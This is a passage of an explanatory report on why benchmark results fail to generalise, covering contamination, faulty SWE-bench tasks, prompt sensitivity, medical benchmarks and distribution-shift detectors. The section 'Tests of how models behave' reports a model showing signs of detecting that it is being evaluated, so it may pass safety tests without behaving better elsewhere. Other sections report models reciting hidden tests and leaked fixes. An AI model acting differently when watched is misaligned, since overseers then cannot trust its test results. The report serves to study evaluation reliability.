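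A fall in accuracy after a certain date doesn't prove contamination, because the newer problems may be harder. Comparing models with different cut-off dates helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose one model's training data end in June and another's in December. If the problems became harder in July, both models should do worse from July. If the first model's accuracy falls in July and the second's in January, contamination is the better explanation.

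Dated tests have other weaknesses. A new problem may closely resemble an old one, and there are often few new problems to use. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. New problems can also soon end up in training data. The 2025 AIME was a clean test for models trained in 2024, but its problems and solutions could have been in the training data of the models that Golikov and colleagues tested in 2026.

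### How much of a score comes from memory

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports checking for this in four base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the test's next questions in order, with their answers, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original.

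They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. The share of HumanEval questions counted as leaked was 96% for the ERNIE model, 74% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. They then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. The ERNIE model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four.

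That calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. The last column below shows the ERNIE model's accuracy on the questions it did not recite, calculated from the other three columns.

| Benchmark | Original score | Share of questions recited | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the rest |
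|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86% |

By this measure, contamination added about 5 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on the other two. The true effect could be larger, because the model may also have trained on the remaining questions without reciting them word for word, and only six HumanEval problems remained. The recitations prove that the test questions were in the training data, but to measure how much this raised the scores, researchers would have to test the model on new questions of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

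Indirect signs of memorisation are harder to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid a word or an answer option in test questions and asked six models to fill it in. They found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. But one model, DeepSeek-R1, partly reconstructed 76.6% of the questions and reproduced none word for word. One might also expect this from a model that has learned the subject well.

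Contamination can raise scores without changing which model comes first. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the answers of 47 models to original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The method can detect contamination, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K test questions fell 17 places on the reworded versions, but it fails if a model has trained on the reworded questions.

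Rewording can also make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, even models used as uncontaminated references scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted an uncontaminated model's drop before judging whether another model was contaminated, since otherwise they would have found contamination almost everywhere.

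The 47 models date from 2024 or earlier, and they kept their order because contamination had affected most of them about equally. The shares for HumanEval in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* vary widely, from 7% to 96%. Rankings of newer models may therefore be less reliable, particularly when their scores are close.

### Faulty and leaked coding tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. In each task, the model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and its repair must pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then reported scores on this set at most major launches. OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026.

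OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tasks and contamination. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required one particular solution, such as a function with a name not given in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

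The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. That best score had risen only 6 points in six months, and the flawed tasks, rather than the models, may have caused much of the slowdown.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model reproduced the original repair, or exact details of it, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning drew on information about a later version of the software to identify a setting that the tests required but the task description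 did not.

The evidence for faulty tasks is more precise than the evidence for leaked answers, because engineers counted the faulty tasks. OpenAI showed that the models had seen some of the answers but did not estimate how many points this added. Overly strict tests also increase the advantage of having seen the answers, because they reject a model that finds its own correct repair and accept one that remembers the original repair.

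OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. An audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task required a website to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Faulty tests can make a score too high if they are too lenient, or too low if they are too strict.

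Some models had also copied the correct fix from the project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis therefore replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents in June 2026. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The replacement raised Codex's overall rating from 65 to 76, although the model had not changed.

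OpenAI named no successor this time. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as candidates. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that rankings should be trusted only if their operators publish audits of the tasks, checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. This seems a reasonable minimum, since engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed at least 82 bad ones.

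*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, on MaxxBench, a set of 89 DeepSWE tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Reuse did little harm to the image benchmarks that researchers rebuilt, so drops this large would be a notable change if overfitting caused them. But the changed tasks may simply be harder, and the results include no comparison with people or with models that could not have seen the originals.

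There is more specific evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro remembers hidden tests. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it stated rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses. For example, in a task about harmonising a melody, it listed the ranges of the four voices, which it could also have learned from a music textbook. However, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict such a rule. The model kept applying the rule, whereas a model that was only guessing well would have followed the new instructions.

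### Different prompts, scoring programs and tools

A language model's score also depends on its instructions, the program that extracts its answers and the tools it can use. The usual program for GSM8K takes the last number in a response as the answer. If a model correctly wrote "190 kiwis over 3 days", the program would record 3. Zhang and colleagues had people read some models' badly formatted answers, and this didn't change their main results. They also raised the response limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) because the usual limit cut some models off mid-calculation.

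Długosz and colleagues changed the worked examples that came before each question. Eight models had a significant drop in accuracy on altered questions, but for five of them the drop was not significant with any of four other prompts. Llama-3-8B became much less accurate when the examples were worded differently, and often gave no answer. A team that tried only one prompt could therefore mistake a model's trouble with the format for weakness in mathematics.

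Two of the prompts asked for a short Python program, which the researchers ran to get the answer. This removed the effect of large numbers. It also removed the significant drop in accuracy for the model Phi-2, which had persisted when the researchers only reworded the prompt. Phi-2's main problem was probably arithmetic, and a user who lets it run code would not see the same drop.

An agent's score also depends on the program through which the model works. Epoch AI, which uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, made major improvements to its program for that benchmark in February 2026. Its scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable, even for the same model. In the identity for S − S′, the model f therefore has to include the prompt and the tools as well as the weights.

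### Medical questions without the images

Removing information from a question can show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) appears to be the final version of *The illusion of readiness* (2025), which tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even when essential inputs such as the images were removed. They also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt and gave convincing but wrong explanations.

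Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about medical scans correctly with the images and 60% without them, when guessing would get 20%. Most of its advantage over guessing comes from the text, perhaps because the wrong options are implausible, so its 80% score would be a poor measure of how well it reads scans. Gu et al. (2025) rated medical benchmarks with help from clinicians and found that the benchmarks measured quite different skills, although people often treat them as interchangeable.

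The models tested may have been out of date by the time the paper appeared. The 2025 version discusses GPT-5, while TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes another study in the same journal that used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may be less sensitive to changes in prompts, but the benchmarks would still be flawed, because if one model can answer a question about a scan without seeing the scan, a stronger model probably can too.

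The same weakness limits what we can conclude from the study that TechTarget describes, in which the three general models beat two specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. The result helps compare these systems on exam questions, but a hospital would still need to test them on its own cases, with the information its doctors have.

### Tests of how models behave

Developers also test whether models behave well, for example whether they act dishonestly to reach a goal. Good results on these tests can likewise fail to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases like those in one test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which was quite different from the test, cut the model's own misbehaviour on it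 to about zero. A good score is therefore better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the developers did not train on similar cases.

Unlike a network that reads X-rays, a language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document about the model's safety tests, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). This doesn't show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use. But if a new version misbehaves less often in tests, it may behave better everywhere, or it may only detect more of the tests. New scenarios can't distinguish between these explanations if the model detects that they are tests too.

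## How to test whether a benchmark result generalises

A team that wants to know whether a published accuracy will hold on its own data should first reproduce that accuracy on the original data. Otherwise, it can't interpret a lower score on other data. It can then test the method on people, hospitals or years left out of training, and finally on new cases of its own.

### Start with the original score

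The quickest check is to run the released weights on the original test set, which should give almost exactly the published score. If it doesn't, the team running the test may have resized the images differently, downloaded another version of the files or used another scoring program. If the weights aren't public, the team can retrain the model with the original code and several random seeds, then compare the average score with the published one.

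A matching score shows that the team has the right program, but a leak may still have made the score too high. If fixing a leak lowers the original accuracy from 95% to 88%, the team should compare its new data with 88%.

### Hold out whatever will be new

Baygin and colleagues advise developers to decide what will be new when the model is in use before choosing how to split the data. A single split by the right unit, such as the patient or the hospital, is better than an elaborate scheme that uses the wrong one. If the model will be used on new patients at the same hospital, all of a patient's records, including scans of both eyes, should stay together in either the training set or the test set. If it will be used at a new hospital, on a new software project or in a later year, developers should hold out a whole hospital, a whole project or the latest year for testing.

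Developers with data from several hospitals can hold out each hospital in turn and train on the rest. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested this method on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the US and Europe. They set one source aside and used the other four to make two estimates of how well a model would do on it. They made the first by mixing the four sources and dividing the recordings at random into four parts, and the second by holding out each of the four sources in turn. They then checked both estimates against the source they had set aside.

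The table gives the errors in AUC, averaged over the 17 labels in the recordings. A positive average error means the estimate was too high. The typical error also includes the spread between sources.

| Model | Average error, random parts | Average error, whole sources | Typical error, random parts | Typical error, whole sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
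| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Holding out whole sources removed most of the optimism in the estimates. It reduced the typical error in the estimates for the two neural networks much less, because the sources differ so much. A hospital that got a ResNet with an estimated AUC of 0.90 could still find that the true figure was 0.76. The averages are also uncertain because there were only five sources. The ResNet's average of −0.006 could easily be off by 0.1.

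Developers who use the held-out scores to choose their settings need another layer of splitting, or the scores will be too high again. In nested cross-validation, they set one hospital aside, choose the settings by holding out each remaining hospital in turn, and then test the model on the hospital they set aside. They repeat this for every hospital, so five hospitals and 20 candidate settings require 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 training runs. Baygin and colleagues think the extra training runs may not be worthwhile if the developers fixed every setting beforehand and have a large untouched test set.

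New data can differ from the training data in several ways at once, and introducing these differences in stages shows how much each one matters. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to locate people in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. A random split overstated precision by 0.14 compared with a test on new phones, and by 0.41 compared with a test on new people. One reason is that they had cut each recording into overlapping windows, so a random split put parts of the same few seconds in both the training and test sets.

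Platte and colleagues went back to one mine 34 months later and tested the old networks, unchanged, with a newer phone and a person the networks hadn't trained on. Of 299 training runs with the same settings, 95% had a precision of at least 0.39, against about 0.02 for guessing. They prefer this lower limit to the average because a user gets only one trained network. With another group of settings, the average over repeated runs was well above chance, but the worst 5% of runs scored less than a tenth of what guessing would.

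The gap between a random and a grouped split is often small:

- Activity recognition: in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), a network that recognises activities from motion sensors had an average F1 of 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 with whole people held out.
- Peptides: *Refnd* (2026) predicted how well small proteins kill microbes. A neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measurements under a random split, compared with 0.599 for a linear model. With similar peptides kept on one side, both fell to about 0.51, and the network's advantage disappeared.
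- Satellite images: in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), the random split gave the higher AUC in 20 of 30 repetitions. A fair coin would do that about once in 20 tries, and the repetitions all reused one dataset, so this is weak evidence of any gap.

A gap can reflect real differences in the people or regions left out of training, as well as leakage. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) makes this point about Sri Lanka, where recall fell from 0.870 to 0.829 when the split kept neighbouring areas together. With whole provinces held out, recall was 0.944 in the best province and 0.793 in the third best. A government mapping a province that has no survey data needs the results for held-out provinces, whatever the cause of the gap.

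### Collect new cases by a written rule

Before collecting a new test set, the team should write down how many cases it will gather, which ones it will exclude and how people will label them. Otherwise it may stop collecting when the score looks right, or drop cases after seeing the model fail on them. For ImageNetV2, small choices of this kind moved accuracy by several points. If the team matches new cases to old ones by a noisy score, such as a few people's votes, it should check the match with fresh votes.

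The rarest class that matters usually determines how large the new test set must be. For example, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 140 patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have the disease, a team needs to sample about 2,800 patients to find that many. Alternatively, it can sample patients with and without the disease separately and report sensitivity and specificity.

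Getting reliable results for every class takes more labelled data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that output a short list of labels that should contain the correct label equally often in every class. For K classes and a margin of ε, the number of labelled cases needed per class is proportional to (log K)/ε². Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many labels, while going from 10 classes to 100 only doubles the number per class.

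The people who label the new cases should also relabel a random sample of the old ones, without knowing which are which. If they disagree with the original labels on 8% of the old cases, differences in labelling could explain several percentage points of a drop in accuracy.

If the team can't label everything, it should choose the cases to label at random. Labelling whichever cases are convenient can bias the result. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people from richer areas, who find it easier to attend the appointments that produce a diagnosis, so they are more likely to have a label. The team can correct for this by estimating each person's chance of having a label, but only if the recorded information explains who gets one.

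Besides accuracy, the team should report sensitivity, specificity and AUC, each with a confidence interval based on the number of independent patients rather than images. The team should also choose subgroups in advance, such as those defined by scanner, age or hospital, because searching through dozens of groups afterwards will nearly always turn up one with poor results.

The model may also fail on a group that nobody identified beforehand. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), Zhou, Fathony and colleagues use part of a small labelled sample from the new population to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model's answer is right, and use the rest to calibrate the results. The audit model can use the input, the original model's confidence and the input's distance from the original model's training data. The method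 assumes that later cases come from the same population as the sample, but it assumes nothing about how the data changed. If that population changes again, the audit model may also be wrong.

### Separate the program from the data

Suppose a team has both the original code and its own reimplementation, and scores each on the old and the new data:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 95% | 80% |
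| Reimplementation | 90% | 74% |

Accuracy falls by 21 points from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the program lowers it by 5 points (95% to 90%), and changing only the data lowers it by 15 (95% to 80%). These add up to 20, and the remaining point appears only when both change, because the reimplementation loses 16 points on the new data while the original code loses 15.

A researcher who ran only the bottom right cell would compare 74% with the published 95% and probably report that the model loses 21 points on new data. A hospital that needs 78% accuracy might then reject a model that would have given it 80%. If the researcher had also run the reimplementation on the old data, the result of 90% would have shown that the program caused part of the fall.

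The remaining 1-point difference is weak evidence unless the test sets are large. With 1,000 cases in each set, its margin of error is about 4 points either way, assuming the four scores are independent. Scoring both programs on the same cases and comparing them case by case would reduce that margin. If each program trains its own weights, the team should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since an unlucky run could account for much of the 5 points.

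The 15 points could still come from leakage, overfitting, different labels or a real shift. Retraining the model with the original code on part of the new data helps narrow down the cause. If accuracy then returns to about 95%, the old weights didn't suit the new cases. If it stays near 80%, the new task may be harder, the new training set may be too small, or the 95% may have been too high from the start.

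### What unlabelled data can show

Labelling new data is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy without labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every kind of shift. They give an example where the same data imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. Most methods assume the relation between input and label hasn't changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

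If only the mix of classes has changed, testers can work out the new mix from the model's answers. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 14% of patients at a new clinic, and a share p of all patients there are sick, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14, so p is 5%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) refines the estimate one case at a time. All such methods assume that sick patients look the same as before and that healthy patients do too. If a new scanner had lowered the specificity to 80%, the model would flag 23.5% of the same patients, and the formula, which still assumes 90%, would put the share of sick patients at 17% instead of 5%.

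### A classifier that separates old data from new

A team can check whether the inputs have changed by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Recht and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a version in which the classifier trains on equal numbers of old and new inputs. If nothing has changed, its accuracy on held-out inputs should be close to 50%.

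A shift test reliably warns of lost accuracy only if harmful changes are visible in the inputs and harmless ones aren't. Either condition can fail. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues ran such a test on batches of 10 to 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, where models lose accuracy. It raised an alarm only 3 to 4% of the time, even though they had set it to allow false alarms 10% of the time. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), a shift test flagged a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in one were slightly rotated, but a separate check indicated that the difference was harmless.

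In the heart recordings, too, an easily detected change had a modest effect. A network identified the source of a recording with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source, yet the transformer's AUC was only about 0.04 lower than expected at a new source. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) explains why a detectable change and a drop in performance don't always occur together. Most shift tests compare the inputs without considering the model in use, and a change in how people label the data may not show up in the inputs.

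A negative result also depends on the classifier. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) found that a shallow network missed more shifts than a deep one. With labels from both sources, a team can use the tests in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) to check separately for changes in the inputs, in the labels and in the relation between them.

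### Agreement between models

When models' accuracies on old and new data lie on a line, a team can often estimate that line without labelling the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, first on old inputs and then on new ones. On the probit scale, these agreement rates formed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The team can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old.

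For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on ImageNetV2, while the line fitted to labelled images predicts 68.7%. With a refined version of the method, Baek and colleagues' predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNetV2. A team with only one network can compare versions saved during its training, but the average error on ImageNetV2 then rose to 3.6 points.

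The method assumes that the line for agreement between models matches the line for accuracy, which was true for neural networks but not for other kinds of model. A team can at least check without labels whether agreement forms a line. It didn't on the tumour images of Camelyon17 or the wildlife pictures of iWildCam, where the accuracy estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

Agreement between networks is a less reliable guide to accuracy when they share a shortcut. If every network relies on the same hospital marker, and that marker misleads them at a new hospital, they can all agree on the wrong answer. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that accuracy forecasts based on agreement are systematically too high when models rely on such cues.

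### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Garg and colleagues' own method needs only one model. If the model is right on 90% of old cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of old cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is their forecast of accuracy on those cases, so if 78% exceed it, they forecast 78% accuracy.

This forecast assumes that the confidence level separates the same proportions of right and wrong answers in the new data. That was close to true for rebuilt versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the average errors were 0.8 and 2.9 points. The average errors were much larger, from 7 to 18 points, on four datasets that contained unfamiliar kinds of object within the old classes. For example, a network that learned "dog" from some breeds can be confidently wrong about others, which makes the forecast too high.

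### Detectors of harmful shift

Recent detectors are designed to raise an alarm only when a change in the data lowers accuracy. D3M, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, keeps a network's features and learns a distribution of plausible final layers. It samples many of these layers and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the original network. The developers repeat this on held-out old data to find the normal range, and D3M raises an alarm when the rate on a new batch is above that range.

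D3M is based on the assumption that plausible models disagree more where the original model has become unreliable. With 50 new cases, it detected the change 74% of the time on CIFAR-10.1 and 99% on Camelyon17. On heart disease records from other hospitals, its detection rate was erratic, averaging 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), by Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, describes CALD, a related detector for pretrained networks that classify tabular data using examples supplied with each query. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its answers on the new batch while still classifying labelled old cases correctly. This is harder when the new cases resemble the old ones, so CALD flags the batch if the answers change unusually easily.

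CALD was tested on 14 changes of data, each counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With a network called TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful changes at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. Its record on the seven harmless changes was mixed. It always raised an alarm on hospital readmissions, where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points, and on bank marketing, where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points. The bank marketing alarm was hardly false, since the drop was only 0.4 points short of the cutoff.

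Better engineering is unlikely to entirely eliminate failures like the readmissions case. Accuracy depends on how many new cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but a detector without labels also responds to changes elsewhere. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues prove a result to this effect. They also exclude pure label shift and concept shift from CALD's scope, so a change in how doctors define pneumonia might not trigger an alarm.

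An alarm is therefore a reason to label some cases. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model still works well, so a hospital should keep labelling a small random sample of cases after it installs a model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sensibly defines the problem to look for as an average loss too far above its level under normal conditions. The threshold should allow for repeated checks, because a test with a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm will often give one if someone runs it every day.

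### Stress tests, hidden test sets and checklists

In a stress test, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the answer, or remove something the model should need. For example, they swap the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, add an irrelevant clause to an arithmetic problem, or hide the scan in a medical question. People should confirm that the correct answer is the same after the change. The researchers also need a harmless edit as a control, to show that the model doesn't react to just any change.

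Stress tests reveal only the weaknesses they are designed to check for. Passing them is also not good evidence of accuracy on other data, as Taori and colleagues found for tests that used artificial blur and noise.

A hidden test set helps prevent models from being tuned to the test. The organisers keep the labels, limit how often anyone can submit, and ideally save some examples for a single final score. A hidden test set can't reveal a shortcut that works on all data from the original source. It must also stay out of training data, unlike the coding tests that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to have memorised.

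Reporting standards list the details others need to judge or repeat a study. REFORMS, a checklist from Kapoor, Narayanan and others, has 32 questions for scientific papers that use machine learning, including how the authors ruled out leakage and which population their claims apply to. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items for studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Baygin and colleagues point out that "we used 10-fold cross-validation" isn't enough. Authors also need to state the independent unit, which data each preparation step used, how they chose the model and how they combined the scores.

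There is little evidence that checklists change practice. More of the accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in the year that the organisers introduced a checklist, but the organisers had also begun to ask for code directly, and there was no comparison group. Five years after the original TRIPOD appeared in 2015, most of the papers on COVID-19 scans that Roberts and colleagues reviewed still left out details needed to reproduce the models. Many of those authors may never have heard of TRIPOD, which suggests that a checklist does little unless journals enforce it. A complete report can still describe a bad split, but readers then have a chance to notice the problem.

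### Which test for which cause

| Suspected cause | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Put an interval around the difference between the two scores, and train with several seeds |
| Test-set overfitting | Score the model on unused examples from the original collection |
| Data leakage | Remove duplicates, split by person or source, retrain, and see whether the old score falls |
| Different implementation | Run both programs on both datasets |
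| Different labelling | Have the new labellers relabel a sample of old cases |
| Different mix of cases | Reweight the old test set to the new mix, and see whether its score approaches the new one |
| Changed relation between input and label | Compare accuracy on similar old and new cases, using new labels |
| Unsuitable threshold | Compare AUC on the old and new data, then try a new threshold on separate new cases |
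| Shortcut | Change the suspected cue alone, and hold out whole sources |
| Contamination | Write new questions, and check that people find them as easy as the old ones |
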